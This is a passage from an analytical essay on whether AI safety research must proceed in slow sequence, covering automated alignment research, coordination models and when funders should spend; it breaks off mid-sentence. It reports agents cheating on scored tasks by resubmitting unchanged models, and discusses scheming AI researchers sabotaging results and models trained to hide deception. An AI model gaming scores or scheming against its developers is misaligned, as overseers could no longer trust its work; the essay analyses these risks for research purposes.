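Christiano's later view was close to neutral. In an interview while he was at OpenAI, Robert Wiblin asked him whether it would be good if all AI progress, on both safety and capabilities, went 20 percent faster. Christiano thought it would not matter much for alignment, because mostly everything would happen sooner. He expected smaller effects that are hard to reason about, such as changes in how much computing hardware exists, or what political changes have happened, by the time powerful AI arrives. He thought the speedup would make little net difference to the long-term future, and that its main benefit would be to people and animals alive over the next hundred years.

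This follows easily if safety research goes 20 percent faster, but someone who holds the strong serial view would deny that it can. Suppose the deadline is 30 years away and the safety work is a 27-year chain. If both speed up by 20 percent, the deadline is 25 years away and the chain takes 22.5 years, so the work finishes in time. If only capabilities speed up, the chain still takes 27 years and misses the deadline by two. The neutral view assumes equal acceleration, so it doesn't show that safety work is easy to speed up.

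Christiano thought that many more machine-learning researchers would work on alignment as the problem became more obvious, so nobody would have to save up effort for later. He also hoped that safety specialists would gather at whichever organisations came close to building dangerous systems. But he did not recommend waiting for them, because nobody knew how hard alignment was and early work would help people find out. If it turned out to be very hard, people would need to know as soon as possible, because they would then have a stronger reason to coordinate.

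### Putting more people on theory

Even if the decisive work is theoretical, extra people can still take over a theorist's chores, as the forum discussion of serial theory work proposed. If chores and administration fill half her working hours, this could at most double her pace, cutting 25 years of work to twelve and a half. She could then meet many deadlines that she would otherwise miss. This help would make no difference if the field had to wait for a new generation, as in Soares's slower route to new concepts.

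The contributor who proposed a hundred or a thousand small teams wanted each to have a mathematician, a programmer, a machine-learning theorist and a manager. He thought research groups undervalue managers, who can prevent burnout and keep independent-minded people on one task. If each team has a 1 percent chance of success and the teams succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63 percent with a hundred teams and almost 100 percent with a thousand. But the 1 percent was a guess, and the teams' chances would not be independent if they all relied on the same mistaken idea.

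Larger numbers may also help researchers find the right colleagues. From his time in academia, the same contributor estimated a chance of between 1 in 200 and 1 in 1,000 that two competent researchers would think about a new problem similarly enough, and get on well enough, to make each other more productive. Ten newcomers would give an established theorist at most a 5 percent chance of finding such a partner. A thousand would include between one and five suitable partners on average, if she could find them. So a field could gain little from its first few recruits and still have good reason to keep recruiting.

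### Work that has to wait for the end

Some safety work cannot begin until powerful AI is nearly here. In *“Endgame safety” for AGI*, the safety researcher Steven Byrnes gives the example of going through the source code of an artificial general intelligence (AGI) and asking, for each line, what would happen if it had a bug or a cosmic ray flipped a bit. Nobody can do this before the code exists. He expects researchers to discover many larger problems only while building such a system, and he doubts that anyone denies the importance of this late work.

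Byrnes warns against two conclusions that people draw from it. One is that they should reach the endgame as soon as possible so that the important work can start. He answers that bringing the endgame forward by some number of years is like putting every safety researcher into hibernation for that long and then waking them up. They would do better to spend those years on the work they can already do, and then do the late work too. After a commenter doubted that many people seriously hold this view, Byrnes added a more careful version, that the endgame is more likely to go well if it comes sooner. For example, there might be less spare computing power for the first AGI to use, so progress would be slower and leave more time to react. He rejected this as well, because it requires guessing which obstacles to AGI and to safety will be overcome first.

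Another commenter gave a reason for haste that the hibernation comparison does not address. Suppose AI systems do much of the safety research just before AGI. Suppose also that three companies have the best models today, and one of them works mostly on safety. About a third of the automated research might then go to safety. If people wait two years and five less careful companies catch up, the share falls to an eighth. The commenter acknowledged that this depends on many assumptions, including that these systems could do useful alignment research and that people could trust them with it.

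Byrnes also rejects a second conclusion, closer to Ord's advice, that it is sensible to save resources for the researchers at the end. Byrnes agrees that they will know much more about how AGI works and may have early versions to test, but thinks they will be much worse off in other ways. If they delay, somebody less careful will probably go ahead. They will not have years to develop concepts, persuade sceptics or build and debug complicated tools. If they hire many people quickly, they will have to take some who know less or need long training. A safety warning will also come too late to steer developers towards a different design, because no other approach could catch up.

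Researchers may also find that having the dangerous system in front of them is not enough. Byrnes imagines researchers with code that reliably produces deception. They might not know how to stop it, or they might train the system to hide its deception better and believe that they had cured it. If the answer was to discard the design and start again, they would not have time. Byrnes concludes only that people should plan for both kinds of work, and none of this gives a figure for how much research must come early. But it does mean that Ord's tenfold advantage for later research cannot apply right up to the end, because research loses value if people leave it too late to finish or act on.

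### Safety measures for any date

Google DeepMind has prioritized safety measures that it could use at short notice. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, call this an "anytime" approach. They thought it plausible that powerful AI would arrive by 2030, so they concentrated on protections that developers can quickly add to the way they build AI now, such as monitoring a model's outputs, limiting what it has access to, and using AI systems to help people judge its work. A company that takes this approach can improve its protections each year and use the best it has if powerful AI arrives early, whereas theoretical research that must be done in sequence may offer no protection until the last step is finished.

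They left slower foundational research out of the plan because of the deadline, though they said that work which could take many years to produce results might bring greater safety benefits. If powerful AI may come within five years, a developer needs something it can use by then, even if the best protection would take twenty. People who hold the strong serial view could accept that reasoning and still say that the result will not be good enough, so the choice is not evidence that D is short. The plan is also itself a research agenda with many unsolved problems.

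The same forecast bears on Christiano's second claim. In 2013 he thought it unlikely that a large part of the relevant AI work was already under way, so he doubted that a temporary boost to the economy would make that work much more parallel. There is much less reason for that doubt if powerful AI may be only a few years away.

Shah and colleagues also put off work on some dangers that present AI systems do not pose, including new ones that might come with superintelligence. Their reasoning resembles Ord's. Research on distant problems may produce protections that turn out to be unworkable or unnecessary, and protections are much easier to design once people know how the dangerous ability will arise. For most technologies they favour releasing a product in stages and fixing problems as they appear, but they reject waiting for the harm to occur when it could be severe enough to damage humanity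 as a whole. Their example is the Manhattan Project, whose scientists had to rule out by theory the possibility that a nuclear weapon would ignite the atmosphere.

Deferring work on a danger is safe only if people see the danger coming early enough to respond. The plan therefore assumes that AI abilities will not make large sudden jumps when computing power and research effort increase gradually, but it allows for fast progress in calendar time. If AI systems speed up AI research, several generations of models could appear within a year or two. Even if each were only a modest step beyond the last, researchers who waited for the first signs of a danger before starting ten years of theory would be too late. Shah and colleagues propose to address this by having AI systems speed up safety research as well.

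## The view that automated researchers will shorten the sequence

Proponents of a third position accept that much safety research has to be done in sequence but deny that it will take decades. They expect automated researchers, AI systems that do research tasks with little or no human help, to take the remaining steps much faster than people could. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith expects that if AI speeds up capabilities work while safety work still depends on slow and scarce human researchers, the humans will run out of time unless somebody holds capabilities back.

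Carlsmith would aim first for AI that safely does all the thinking in alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. He argues that building this cannot be harder than building an aligned superintelligence, and that whoever built it would then have much faster help with the rest of the work.

### Copies, speed and judgment

A company that has trained one automated researcher can run many copies of it. This speeds up work that can be done in parallel, but not work that must be done in sequence. If Soares is right that some pieces of alignment take 25 calendar years, a million copies that think at human speed would also need 25 years, unless one of them found a faster approach.

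Faster thinking shortens a chain. If AI takes every step ten times as fast as people, the 25 years become two and a half. If it speeds up only 80 percent of the chain, the total is seven years, because 20 years shrink to two and the other five stay the same. Those five years might consist of long experiments, or of waiting for people to check one result before anyone builds on it, and even infinitely fast thinking would not shorten them. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) similarly argues that total output at AI companies tends to rise by less than the speed-up on the tasks that people do, because labour is only one part of research.

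Better judgment can remove steps altogether, including slow ones. Suppose the stubborn five years are all experiments, and a researcher who chooses experiments well needs only half as many in a row. The chain then takes four and a half years instead of seven.

*TasteVal* (2026) compares AI models with human experts at judging which experiments are worth running. It expresses this skill as a multiple of the computing power available for experiments, and estimates that the multiple doubles with every 4.6 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general score of AI ability. The AI Futures Model, a simulation of AI progress, previously used about eight points per doubling. With the new figure, the share of simulations in which better judgment alone makes AI research keep accelerating rises from 51 to 88 percent. But the test covers only experimental judgment, and the simulations rely on an assumption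 about the other parts of research taste. A model could be very good at choosing training experiments and still judge poorly which definition of a goal deserves ten years of work.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) presents an economic model of AI research that also distinguishes between more researchers and better ones. Making AI cheaper to run adds automated researchers, much as population growth adds human ones, while making it more capable raises the ceiling on research capacity without adding labour. In the model, growth eventually slows if either kind of progress is too weak. If the set of tasks that only people can do shrinks too slowly, people become the bottleneck, however many copies of the AI are running.

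### Trammell's model

Most models of an AI research boom rely on the growing number of copies, and assume that each doubling of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion. Phil Trammell, the head of economics at the research organisation Epoch AI, instead assumes that effective research is limited by either raw input, such as researchers and computing power, or "parallelization technology", whichever is scarcer. By parallelization technology he means the tools for dividing the work, coordinating it and combining the results. Anthropic's agent teams, in which many AI agents work on one project, are an example. A company that can run 100,000 automated researchers but can keep only 20,000 usefully busy gets the work of 20,000.

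This changes the usual story about AI improving itself, in which better algorithms let a company run more automated researchers on the same chips, and those researchers find still better algorithms. Trammell describes three possible outcomes, depending on how quickly parallelization technology improves. The table illustrates them with invented numbers. In it, the first doubling of algorithm quality takes a year, each doubling needs twice as much effective research as the last, and each lets the company run four times as many researchers.

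| Researchers the company can coordinate after each doubling | Months for the first four doublings | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Four times as many, keeping up with the copies | 12, 6, 3, 1.5 | An explosion, as in the usual models, with all later doublings inside two years |
| Three times as many | 12, 8, 5.3, 3.6 | A slower explosion, with all later doublings inside three years |
| Twice as many | 12, 12, 12, 12 | Steady exponential growth that never accelerates |

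Trammell thinks that a shortage of researchers has usually held technology back more than a shortage of ways to coordinate them. We can therefore infer little from past growth rates about what happens when the number of researchers suddenly multiplies. He says that hardly anybody has measured the effect of coordination, but he does not claim that coordination will prevent or even delay an explosion.

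Trammell's two bottlenecks are the serial depth of experiments, which more chips cannot shorten, and the coordination of thought. A million automated researchers are useful only if they can make plans that do not overlap, learn from each other's results and combine what they find. AI may have a large advantage over people in coordination, because a new copy starts with everything its colleagues know and can read their code and logs. It does not need the months of training that delayed Brooks's software project. Trammell thinks this could produce a large one-time increase in how many researchers can usefully work together.

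Copies also share their biases. He suggests that Einstein and Bohr together may have moved quantum mechanics forward faster than a hundred copies of Einstein would have. He expects that developers will eventually be able to make AI teams more varied than human ones, though AI teams are much less varied now.

Soares describes a bottleneck slightly different from both of these, in which a theorist is held up by a missing concept rather than by a training run or a colleague's report. A mind that thought ten times as fast might find the concept ten times as soon. Trammell's model mainly limits what copies can do, and he lists better judgment in each copy as a separate way for AI to speed up research.

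He proposes measuring the limit by giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem for a fixed period. His example is NanoGPT, a small language model that people compete to train as efficiently as possible. Researchers could see how large a group gets before its agents mostly duplicate each other's work, and how much that size rises with better coordination tools. Fixing the period separates the effect of crowding from the tendency of ideas to get harder to find. He has also suggested examining whether past improvements to NanoGPT work independently of each other. If so, people could have discovered them all at once, but if they help only in combination, people probably had to find them in order.

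The second test is closer to the question of serial dependence, because it checks for steps that depended on earlier ones. But NanoGPT has a clear score and quick experiments. Evidence that ten thousand agents can usefully divide the work on it would not show that they could divide the work of defining a goal.

### Which research gets faster first

Carlsmith ranks research by how easily people can evaluate it. In "number-go-up" work, they mostly check whether some measurement improved. In normal science, they check whether a hypothesis fits the data or a proof is correct. In conceptual research, they can't rely on experiments or formal proof, so they have to judge the work by thinking about it, as in philosophy. He expects number-go-up work to be the easiest for AI to take over and conceptual research the hardest, because people have a much weaker record of reaching agreement on conceptual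 questions.

Capabilities research has many metrics to improve. Much alignment research is normal science, in his view, but some of it is conceptual, including a good part of what Soares considers serial. The mathematical theory of goals is partly normal science and partly conceptual. Anyone with the training can check a proof about an idealized agent, but the proof does not show that the idealization fits a real AI system.

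In 2026 one forecaster estimated which fields would be first to advance ten times as fast as they do now. They scored five fields of safety research and five of capabilities research on seven factors, such as the quality of feedback, the length of tasks and the need for computing power, then averaged these scores with ratings by AI models. Capabilities fields averaged 6.45 out of 10, ahead of safety fields at 5.21. Agent scaffolding, the software that lets a model act as an agent, scored highest at 7.35, and alignment theory scored lowest at 4.04. Alignment theory needs almost no computing power, which counted strongly in its favour, but it scored 1.4 for quality of feedback.

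The forecaster had spent about a week on this and was very unsure of the weights. The scores also leave out how far the work in each field can be divided, so they can't be used to tell which fields would benefit from more copies of an AI researcher and which would benefit only from faster thinking. One reader disagreed about the length of tasks. Developers must let an AI work for a week, or find a quicker measure, to learn whether it can do a week's work, and this will slow capabilities research as AI improves. The reader thought that many safety questions could be studied in runs of minutes or hours.

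### Ten faults and a score

The most detailed evidence that AI can already do some safety research comes from Chen, Wen and Kirchner's *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026). They had AI agents try to correct ten known faults in small language models, such as deception, agreeing with a user's mistaken belief, and obeying disguised harmful requests.

For each fault, five agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a training method and trained the model with it for about half an hour. It then received a score based on three to five benchmarks, posted the result to a forum all five could read, and tried again. For all ten faults, the top-scoring method beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. Methods chosen for wider testing also worked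 on models up to 4.7 times as large.

Chen and his colleagues also gave 28 human researchers, with an average of two and a half years in AI safety, up to eight hours each to propose methods for seven of the faults. The agents overtook the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and his colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the humans submitted their ideas without seeing a score, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. They see it as a reason to divide the labour, with people choosing what to measure, agents searching for methods and people refining the best ones.

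These tasks are short and scored. A hundred and fifty attempts shared among five agents is about thirty in a row for each, or one every hour and a half. If each attempt took three days, thirty in a row would take three months, and adding a thousand agents would not shorten that unless they found a way to need fewer attempts. Chen and colleagues themselves say that some failures may appear only after an AI has been working for days, and they worry that alignment will then improve more slowly than capabilities, where feedback is easier to get.

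The experiment also gives a little evidence about coordination. In a test on one fault, agents without the forum closed 17 percent of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 23 percent for agents with it. Each figure comes from a single run, so the difference may be chance. The agents were also as alike as Trammell feared. On the fault of giving in to users, 98 percent of their methods used the same basic approach. This did no obvious harm, since agents that explored more widely did not score better, but it could matter far more on a problem whose standard approach is wrong.

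In a further test, the weaker Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its alignment training. Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours and brought the early version's alignment score to 65 percent, compared with 72 percent for the version Anthropic released. This result is relevant to the plan of using each generation of AI to align the next. But the score covered only the ten known faults, and the early version had already received some training relevant to alignment.

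Agents do equally well at improving capabilities when results can be scored. In *Athanor* (2026), four agents spent 104 hours training a small language model and raised its score on six tasks from 15.9 to 67.3, slightly above the 66.5 of the developer's own release. The work cost about $12,000. The agents combined known methods and fixed problems that showed up in their measurements, but invented no new theory of training.

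### Two questions without a score

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested something closer to a researcher's whole job. They took the central questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when the data given to a certain kind of model changes in character. For each question, an agent running Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and computing power for experiments. The original authors then graded its paper.

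They rejected both, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1. The agents had done all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, and had begun with ideas much like the authors' own. They failed at choosing what to do next. The agent studying personas had planned at least 36 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent discarded six approaches within fourteen hours, concluded that no good detector could exist, and never changed its overall plan in the remaining hundred or so hours. The agents' own AI reviewer rejected every draft, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats and making smaller claims.

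These failures matter for serial work because each step depends on someone understanding what the last step showed, and going back if it showed that the route was wrong. An agent that gives up good ideas after weak tests does not get further by working ten times as fast. Kirgis and colleagues doubted that more time would have helped, since both agents left more than half of their model-use budget unspent. They repeated one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, in OpenAI's own agent software. It spent the whole $3,000 budget in just over two days and made many of the same mistakes.

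Even so, the study tested a single step of research, not a sequence of steps that depend on each other. The original authors had worked on their questions for months, not decades, and two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that AI had written the papers, and might have preferred their own approach to the problem. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near, though twelve collaborators who made predictions beforehand gave a median 30 percent chance that a paper would earn at least a weak acceptance. The team could not test Anthropic's strongest model at the time because Anthropic had limited its abilities in this kind of research.

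More recently, researchers have tried to make open questions easier to grade. For *Into the Unknown* (2026), ten scientists contributed 15 unsolved problems in fields such as plasma physics and quantum computing. Each chose a direction for follow-up research and wrote the standard that a good answer would have to meet. An AI that did well on these problems would be doing real research, but a scientist would already have chosen the direction, which is the hard part on the strong serial view.

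*Aligning Autoresearch* (30 October 2026) reports that people still play a pivotal role when AI agents create benchmarks, particularly in coming up with ideas. Chen and colleagues found that their agents did no better when they started from a human researcher's idea than when they chose their own, but those agents already had benchmarks and had to find methods that raised the scores. The agents in the later study had to work out what was worth measuring. Together the two results suggest that people currently contribute most before there is a score, which is also where Soares places the slowest steps.

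### Handing over unfinished research

Vladimir Nesov, a contributor to AI safety forums, argues in *Short Timelines Don’t Devalue Long Horizon Research* that a twenty-year research programme may be worth starting even when powerful AI is only five years away, if automated researchers can continue the work. People can direct AI better in a line of research they already understand. Even a hopelessly incomplete theory can therefore serve as a prompt, and without one people would have to rely more on the AI's judgment about what to study. Nesov thinks this applies especially to agent foundations and decision theory, which have fewer immediate uses than research on today's language models.

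Early human work is worth much more if it sends the AI in the right direction, or helps people recognize a wrong answer, than if it only saves time. Suppose people complete five years of a 25-year chain and AI then does the remaining 20 at ten times the speed. The AI needs two years, compared with two and a half for the whole chain, so five years of human work has saved six months.

The calculation also changes if people begin with the steps that AI cannot speed up. In the version of the chain where five of the 25 years cannot be shortened, finishing those five first would cut the time the AI needs from seven years to two. That is possible only if those steps don't depend on earlier ones. One reader of Nesov's essay gave the example of ageing research, much of which consists of recording very slow changes. Even if AI eventually solves the problem, it will need records that somebody began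 years before.

Other readers questioned whether the handover would happen. One pointed out that somebody has to choose to spend the AI's time on the theory, so a research programme that the leading companies do not respect may never get any of that time. Another replied that several companies sell access to nearly their best models, so outside researchers could do the work without permission. Outside researchers might lose that option if companies kept their strongest models, or most of their computing power, for themselves.

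A more basic objection was that a flawed theory could entrench bad ideas among the researchers who inherit it. The same reader thought that short timelines make long-horizon research about a tenth as useful, because theory takes time away from work on the safety of existing systems. The reader also suspected that theorists like the argument because it justifies what they were already doing.

Chen and colleagues incidentally tested a small version of Nesov's claim. Human ideas did not help their agents as starting points, but those agents could all read a survey of published research. In a single run without the survey, the agents closed 21 percent of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 29 percent with it. Earlier human work may therefore have helped as a body of knowledge. However, published research on familiar faults is far more complete than agent foundations, and the agents could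 use their scores to see which parts of that research were useful.

### A race at higher speed

Automated researchers would also speed up the work that brings dangerous AI closer. Suppose that at today's pace dangerous AI is 15 years away and the safety chain takes 25. After five years, automated researchers arrive and make both kinds of work ten times as fast. Dangerous AI then needs one more year and the safety chain needs two. Safety still finishes last, but delaying dangerous AI by one year would close the gap, instead of the ten years needed without automation. If automated researchers can speed up only 80 percent of the remaining safety work, the gap is 4.6 years. If they start on safety research a year later than on capabilities, they come too late to help.

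Owen Cotton-Barratt (2024), in *AI safety tax dynamics*, thinks capabilities research may well be automated before safety research, partly because people can design better metrics for it. Good safety research may also need some philosophical competence, which he defines as the ability to reason well about questions that have an empirical answer nobody can yet test, such as whether a much stronger AI would do something terrible. He expects safety research's disadvantage to fade, because AI that understands a subject deeply can use its own judgment where a simpler system would need a metric. He thinks the danger is greatest while AI is mildly or moderately superintelligent, when it may be far better at some kinds of research than at others.

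*AI Safety Isn't So Unique* raises the same worry, arguing that alignment may depend more than capabilities on conceptual breakthroughs, which may be harder to get from an AI than normal science. If so, AI would speed up capabilities research first and do little to shorten the slow part of safety research.

Even a very capable automated researcher is of little use to people who cannot tell whether to believe its results. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 2.4 percent of the 1,601 attempts they monitored. In most of these cases, an agent resubmitted an unchanged model to try to get a higher score by chance. They could catch this because they had written down the rules and knew what was being measured, and because their agents were not trying hard to hide it. They cite an argument by Bowkis and colleagues that automated research is more dangerous where supervision is difficult, because people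 will miss some mistakes. AI reviewers may not be ready to catch what people miss. *Aligning Autoresearch* also tests whether agents can locate the cheating in a piece of research, and current agents do not do this well enough.

Carlsmith worries most about scheming, where an AI deliberately works against its developers while appearing to cooperate. A scheming AI researcher could sabotage its results or hold back good ideas. To rule this out, people might need to know how to recognize an AI's goals, which is one of the things they wanted automated researchers to discover.

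Carlsmith hopes to avoid the circle by starting with work that experiments can check. Automated researchers would first do a great deal of this empirical work, including testing ways to supervise AI, look inside it and detect scheming. People would then use the best of those methods to judge conceptual research. He thinks this has a real chance of success but warns that people may not allow enough time for it. He still wants them to be able to restrain capabilities.

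His plan is also a sequence, because nobody can rely on automated conceptual research until the methods for judging it work. If experiments can produce those methods, AI may be able to complete the sequence quickly. If the methods depend on the missing theory, people have to finish that part of the theory before they can trust the automated researchers that were meant to supply it.

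## How strong the view must be to justify starting now

A funder who must decide this year whether to pay for slow safety research can ask how serial the work would have to be for starting now to beat saving her money, even while Soares and his critics disagree about how slow it is. The answer depends on when powerful AI is likely to arrive, and on whether the work has a hard minimum duration or can be sped up by adding researchers, with each one helping less than the last. The numbers below are illustrations made for this text, and their inputs are assumptions, not forecasts.

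### Missing the deadline by a few years

Suppose the work is a chain of steps that takes D years even with unlimited staff, and powerful AI arrives in T years. If the funder starts now, the chain finishes in time when T is at least D. If she waits s years, it finishes in time only when T is at least D + s. As in Soares's toy model, the delay matters only if T falls between D and D + s, so waiting lowers her chance of finishing in time by the probability that it does.

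Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that AI arrives within two years, 25 percent that it arrives between two and five years from now, 30 percent between five and ten, 20 percent between ten and twenty, and 15 percent later, with the chances spread evenly within each period. A seven-year chain of research would finish in year seven if it started now, and in year ten if it started after a three-year wait. The wait therefore matters if AI arrives between years seven and ten. That span is three-fifths of the period with the 30 percent chance, so waiting lowers the chance of finishing before AI arrives by 18 percentage points.

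| Minimum duration, D | Chance of finishing in time, starting now | Chance after a three-year wait | Cost of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 90% | 65% | 25 points |
| 7 years | 53% | 35% | 18 points |
| 17 years | 21% | 15% | 6 points |

Past a certain point, a stronger belief in serial dependence gives less reason to hurry. Somebody who thinks the chain takes seventeen years has, by her own estimate, a 21 percent chance of success if she starts today, and waiting three years lowers it by 6 points. With Soares's 25 years, her chance is at most 15 percent, and if that 15 percent is spread over years 20 to 50, the same wait lowers it by only 1.5 points. The seventeen-year chain loses about the same share of its chance of success as the two-year chain, which loses 25 points out of 90. If nothing else would protect people, gaining six points may still be the best use of her money. But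 a shorter chain, or a way to delay the deadline, may now offer more.

With distant deadlines, the order reverses. If AI is equally likely to arrive at any time between 20 and 50 years from now, waiting three years doesn't reduce the chance of finishing a chain of two, seven or seventeen years in time, but it reduces the chance for a 25-year chain by 10 percentage points. This is closer to how things looked in 2014, when Ord could reasonably advise patience about research he thought needed a two-year lead.

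Waiting also has benefits, since people may later understand the problem better and choose a more useful chain. To make up for the lost time shown in the table, a three-year wait would have to raise the chance that a finished chain is useful by 38 percent for the two-year chain, 51 percent for the seven-year chain and 40 percent for the seventeen-year chain. Ord's tenfold advantage for later research, if it compounds at a constant rate over 25 years, comes to about 32 percent in three years. That is less than all three required increases, so starting now is better in each case, though only slightly for the two-year chain.

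The funder can both start now and save, because only a few people can work on the first step of a chain (Soares's model needs four researchers for its long pieces). She can pay them and invest the rest. She also doesn't need to be sure of the strong serial view. If she gives a one-in-three chance to there being a necessary seven-year chain, and thinks waiting does no harm otherwise, a three-year wait still loses her 6 points, which is a lot to give up to save a few salaries. The difficulty is knowing whom to pay. If the chain she starts has only a one-in-ten chance of being the right one, waiting loses her only 0.6 points.

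### When extra people still help

Now suppose that there is no hard minimum, and that the pace of research rises as L^λ with the number of people working at once. The funder plans to spend her whole fund on one burst of research and has to choose when. If she waits t years, her money grows at a rate g, so she can hire e^(gt) times as many people, who get e^(λgt) times as much done. The value of any given piece of research also rises at a rate n, as nearsightedness fades. Against this, there is a yearly chance h that the deadline arrives, so the chance that it hasn't arrived after t years is e^(−ht). The expected value of the burst therefore changes by a factor of

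e^((λg + n − h)t)

This shrinks with every year of waiting if λg + n is less than h. So spending early beats waiting when

λ < (h − n) / g

The formula assumes that the value of research is proportional to the amount done before the deadline, and that h is the same every year, so the median deadline is 0.69/h years away. λ multiplies g because the fund's growth favours waiting only to the extent that extra people are useful.

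The table uses a g of 20 percent a year. In the last column, n is 9.2 percent, which makes research ten times as valuable after 25 years.

| Median deadline | Early spending wins if λ is below (n = 0) | Early spending wins if λ is below (n = 9.2%) |
|---|---|---|
| 35 years | 0.10 | never |
| 20 years | 0.17 | never |
| 10 years | 0.35 | never |
| 5 years | 0.69 | 0.23 |
| 3 years | any λ up to 1 | 0.69 |

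The shorter the expected deadline, the weaker the serial view needed to justify spending early. With a median of 35 years, only the view that research is almost completely serial is enough, and even that is not enough if nearsightedness fades as fast as in the last column. With a median of five years, fairly ordinary crowding is enough, or a strong but not extreme serial view if nearsightedness fades that fast. With n at 9.2 percent, no serial view, however strong, justifies early spending unless the median is under seven and a half years. A λ of ¾, the value MacAskill and Moorhouse used in one of their calculations, requires a median under 4.6 years even with n at zero.

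In the second model, half-finished research counts for half, so a near deadline is always a reason to spend sooner. But when a chain of research has a hard minimum duration, a deadline can be so short that starting is useless. Someone who thinks an incomplete theory protects nobody should therefore not rely on the second model.

Spending the whole fund at once is wasteful whenever λ is below 1, because the money would achieve more spread over several years. Below the same threshold as before, the best plan is to spend a constant share of the fund each year, equal to (h − n − λg)/(1 − λ). With a five-year median, a λ of 0.3 and n at zero, that is about 11 percent a year. Above the threshold, the funder always gains by waiting a little longer to spend.

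### Results that others build on

Early research may also make later research more productive. Suppose that a finished result becomes more valuable by a percent a year, as other people use it. If h is constant, this does not change the threshold. However long the funder has waited, the expected time left before the deadline is the same, so a late result can expect as many years of use as an early one could, and the extra value multiplies both sides of the comparison equally.

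Whether others build on the results matters when waiting uses up the time that remains. If AI will certainly arrive in exactly ten years, and nobody builds on anybody else's results, the funder should save everything for the last moment. If others do build on them, spending now is better when λ is below (a − n)/g. With a at 10 percent and g at 20 percent, the threshold is 0.5 if n is zero and 0.04 if n is 9.2 percent. People's beliefs about AI usually lie between these extremes. If they think the chance of its arrival will rise sharply in a few years, results that others can build on are a further reason to start now, with a strict chain as the limiting case.

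### A published model of when to spend

*The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) gives a fuller model of the funder's decision. In it, a single funder with about $4 billion for AI safety divides her money each year between research, influence over AI development and savings. Research and influence together determine how prepared she is. The chance that AGI goes well rises with preparedness along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, then steeply, then slowly again. A program searches for the spending plan with the best overall chance of success.

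The table covers three levels of difficulty and three median dates for AGI. It gives roughly what share of her fund the funder should have spent each year up to 2030.

| Median date of AGI | Safety is easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 25% | 30% | 35% |
| 2040 | 18% | 12% | 8% |
| 2050 | 15% | 10% | 5% |

They estimated the actual spending rate at no more than 3 percent a year. The best plan improved the chance of success by between 1.6 and 39 percent compared with spending 4 percent a year, with the largest gains when AGI was close.

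The hard cases are rather like the seventeen-year chain. When AGI is near, the funder should spend heavily to get as far up the curve as she can. When it is far off and safety is hard, she starts on the flat part of the curve, where a little more research achieves almost nothing, so she should save until she can afford to reach the steep part. Even so, Cook and Corlouer found that someone who expects AGI soon should only occasionally hold back money in case it comes late.

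Cook supplied the inputs and says he spent at least five minutes on each, sometimes no more. He guessed that doubling research spending speeds research up by 23 percent, which corresponds to a λ of 0.3 if staff grows with spending. He assumed that the fund is growing at 20 percent a year, slowing towards 8.5 percent, and added a 2 percent yearly chance that some other catastrophe makes the work pointless. With these guesses and n at zero, the simple formula gives a threshold of 0.53 for a 2030 median. A λ of 0.3 is below that, so the formula favours early spending, as his model does. For a 2050 median, the threshold is 0.22 while the fund is growing quickly and 0.53 once growth has slowed, so the formula favours saving first and spending later. In his model, however, the funder spends at least 5 percent from the beginning.

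One likely reason is that about half of the recommended spending goes to influence. Cook expected competition to make influence as much as fifty times more expensive than in 2015, which is a good reason to buy it early but doesn't bear on whether research is serial. The curve also matters, because a funder benefits from reaching its steep part before AGI arrives.

The growth rate depended heavily on one person's fortune. It came from an estimate that money committed to effective altruism had risen from $10 billion in 2015 to $32.3 billion in 2022. Of the 2022 total, $17 billion belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt the month after publication. Without his money, growth was about 6 percent a year. With g at 6 percent and n at zero, the threshold for a 35-year median rises from 0.10 to 0.33, and with a five-year median, spending early is better at any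 λ up to 1. Funders who cannot count on their savings growing quickly therefore have less reason to wait.

Cook and Corlouer also tested what they call serial and parallel research. In their "highly serial" case, research gets more expensive as it accumulates, because the field comes to depend on a few problems that few people can solve. In the parallel case, it gets cheaper. Early spending was higher in both cases than in the neutral case, and the serial result surprised Cook and Corlouer. Rising costs may explain it by making the second half of a research programme worth less than the first, so that saving for a bigger programme later is less attractive.

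In the model's serial case, multiplying spending by a thousand always speeds up research about eightfold, so research has no minimum duration. This is closer to the idea that discoveries get harder to find than to Soares's claim that some steps must wait for others. The model supports early spending when AGI is near, but it cannot show how much a long chain of such steps would strengthen the case for it.

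It comes closer to serial dependence in its treatment of a "fire alarm", a period of about six months in which everybody knows that AGI is coming. Cook guessed that by then only a few people inside the leading company could do useful research, and that doubling the money would speed up that research by only 3.5 percent. Even so, being able to spend a tenth of the fund in those six months raised the measure of success by 36 percent. The prospect of an alarm also made it better to spend more beforehand, which again surprised them.

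When Cook later replaced most of his single guesses with ranges, the best constant rate was 4 to 6 percent a year, and the best simple two-stage plan was about 8 percent until 2030 and 6 percent afterwards. He warned that he had run few samples. The model also leaves out research that other people pay for, and assumes that the funder's spending cannot affect when AGI arrives.

### When to launch

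Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, asks how long the world should wait before launching superintelligence while safety research reduces the risk. He counts only the interests of people alive now. In his basic model, they have 40 more years to live on average without superintelligence and 1,400 with it, if it doesn't kill them. If the only alternative were never to launch, launching at once would lengthen the average life even at a 97 percent risk of killing everybody.

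Waiting for a safer launch is usually better than either when the risk is high and falling. His assumptions imply that the best moment comes when the risk has dropped to

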